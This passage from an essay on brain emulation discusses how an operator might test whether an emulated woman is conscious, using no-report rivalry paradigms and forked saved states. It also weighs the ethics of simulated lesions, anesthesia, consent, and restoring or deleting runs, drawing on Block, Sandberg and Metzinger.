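In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye looks at a different pattern, such as stripes drifting left for one eye and right for the other. The person sees one pattern for a few seconds, then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. Her eyes tend to follow the drift of whichever pattern she currently sees, so a camera can record the switches without her having to report them. In one such experiment, much of the frontal brain activity that had accompanied the switches disappeared when people no longer had to report them.

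An operator could record the emulated woman's simulated eye movements in the same way. A match would be evidence against the hypothesis that she is an imitation whose builders tuned only her speech. Builders can tune eye movements too, so the testers would need to keep recordings of patients' eyes out of the data used to fit the emulation. Even then, the test could not distinguish a conscious copy from an unconscious one, because the eyes of both would follow the stripes in exactly the same way.

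Block argued in 2019 that people don't stop thinking about what they see just because they no longer have to report it. A person with nothing to do during rivalry will probably notice the switches and think about them, and so might a bored monkey. The recordings would then still reflect both seeing and thinking about it. He recommended experiments in which the switches are too inconspicuous for people to notice, such as rivalry between two similar fields of randomly moving dots.

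With an emulation, the operator can get the woman's report and also study a run in which she doesn't give one. He flashes a light, saves her state half a second later, and continues from that state twice. In one run he asks whether she saw the light, and in the other he asks nothing. Because both runs share the same past, he can infer from her answer in the first what she would have said in the second. He can then examine the second run for activity related to the light, without any activity from answering.

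This works only if she isn't expecting a question, since otherwise she may be preparing an answer in both runs. Block's objection still applies, because she may be thinking about the light before anyone asks. The operator could look for signs of such thoughts, or interrupt them by disabling other parts of her brain, but he would need a theory of which activity counts as seeing and which as thinking.

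She can't give reports while she is unresponsive under simulated anesthesia, which makes the perturbational complexity index (PCI) attractive because it doesn't require them. But Phua's work with agents showed that the operator would have to recalibrate PCI for software, and he would probably use her reports to do so.

### The risk to the subject

Better controls require more runs, and if the emulated woman is a conscious copy, she experiences every one. She may suddenly lose half of her sight, and the testers may not tell her why, to keep her from guessing what they expect. In the example above, a match raises the probability that she has experience from 0.30 to 0.46, so each match makes the next test harder to justify.

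In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. According to BioEdge, he thinks we should assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he favors a "better safe than sorry" approach.

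The principle is demanding when the original is a person. No ethics committee would let a researcher destroy a healthy volunteer's V1, although committees approve magnetic pulses that disrupt it briefly. A simulated lesion that the operator can reverse falls somewhere between these, depending on how long it lasts and how much it frightens the emulated person.

Consent is also more complicated than for a human volunteer. The woman who agreed to the scan won't be the one who loses her sight, so the operator should ask her emulation. The emulated woman may agree, then ask him to stop during the test. If he restores the saved state, she won't remember asking and will presumably agree again. Her request to stop should therefore apply to every later run from that state.

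Metzinger is more restrictive than Sandberg. He sets out a principle of avoiding artificial suffering (Metzinger 2013), and in 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Such a ban would make human brain emulation hard to pursue.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. This seems right for lesion tests, since a kind operator offers little protection if his employer can replace him. Linssen and Koene mention a possible rule that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, as we own our bodies. With that control, a subject might be able to end a session without anyone's permission, though not while unresponsive under simulated propofol.

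### Why simulated anesthesia might not protect her

Gizmodo reports that Sandberg proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. A simulated drug needn't have side effects, and the operator can apply it exactly where he wants.

Pain relief is easiest to trust when it stops the pain at its source. The operator can silence the simulated nerves that carry signals from an injured hand, as a local anesthetic does. The woman stays awake and can tell him whether it still hurts. He can also leave the injury out of her simulated body.

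A general anesthetic doesn't allow this check. Suppose the operator gives her simulated propofol before doing something that would otherwise hurt or frighten her. There are at least three possibilities:

- She has no experience with or without the drug, so she doesn't need protection.
- She has experience, and the simulated drug affects it as propofol affects a patient's. She is then about as safe as the patient, who may still dream.
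- She has experience, but the simulated drug removes only her ability to respond and to form memories. She goes through the whole procedure, then says afterward that she remembers nothing.

In all three cases she lies still and later reports no distress. To know whether the drug protected her, the operator would need to know what it does to her experience, which is what the anesthesia test was supposed to help him find out. A match with patients in dose and brain rhythms would somewhat reassure someone who thinks the right organization is enough. Even then, the dose might match only because one error in the model offsets another, as in the microtubule example.

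Pausing the simulation is safer because, on most theories, a model that isn't running has no experience. The operator can remove V1 from the saved file and then restart the emulation, so the removal itself requires no anesthetic.

He needs simulated anesthesia only when he wants to study the drug itself. In that case, he can keep her surroundings harmless, start with doses at which she can still answer, and always give her a way to signal, as the isolated forearm technique does for patients.

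### Whether restoring a saved state undoes a harm

Suppose the lesion frightens the emulated woman for an hour, and the operator then restores the state he saved beforehand. She can see again, is no longer frightened, and doesn't remember the test. The test has no lasting effect on her, but if she experienced fear during that hour, the fear still happened. Similarly, a drug that only erases a dental patient's memory of a painful procedure doesn't reduce the pain she feels during it.

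Restoring a state might also cause harm. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's paper, raises the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation but leaves others running. If the restored woman is the same person as the frightened one, she has lost an hour, as people do under sedation, but if each run is a separate person, the operator has ended someone's life.

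The question becomes more serious the longer a run lasts. The operator might run the emulation for months of simulated time to find out whether she recovers some vision after the lesion. She would learn to use what sight she had left, and might make friends or change her mind about things that mattered to her. Deleting her then to restore her earlier state seems much worse than doing so after an hour.

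The operator doesn't have to delete anyone, though. He can pause the later version and keep the file, or switch V1 back on and let her continue with her memories. Some people may not want either. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulated person who asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. A stored file is a threat to that person because somebody could start it again. The operator should therefore ask the woman before the test what she wants done with any later versions of her.

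Saved states also make a test easy to repeat. Running the lesion 1,000 times from one state would give good statistics, but if the woman is conscious, it would also put her through 1,000 hours of fear that nobody remembers. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs would contain two experiences or only one. Even if they would contain only one, that wouldn't help the operator much, because his runs have to differ in their random fluctuations.
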